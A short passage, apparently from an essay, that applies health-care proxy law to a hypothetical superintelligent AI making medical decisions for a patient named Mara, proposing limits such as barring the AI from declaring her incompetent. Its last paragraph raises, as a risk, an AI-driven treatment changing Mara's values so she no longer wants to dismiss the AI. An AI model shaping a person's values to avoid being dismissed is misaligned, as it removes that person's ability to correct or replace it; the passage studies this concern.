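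The act has other rules worth keeping for AI proxies. An agent can't admit a patient to a mental health facility unless the patient has specifically authorized it in writing. By the same reasoning, a proxy allowed to make Mara's medical decisions shouldn't be allowed to change her in ways no human can describe unless she has specifically authorized that. The act also bars a proxy from finding that the patient lacks capacity, so a superintelligence that would decide for Mara couldn't be the one to declare her incompetent.

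A patient can normally dismiss her agent unless someone has found that she lacks the capacity to do so. Mara could dismiss her AI at any time before the treatment, but once the treatment had begun to change what she valued, she might no longer want to.
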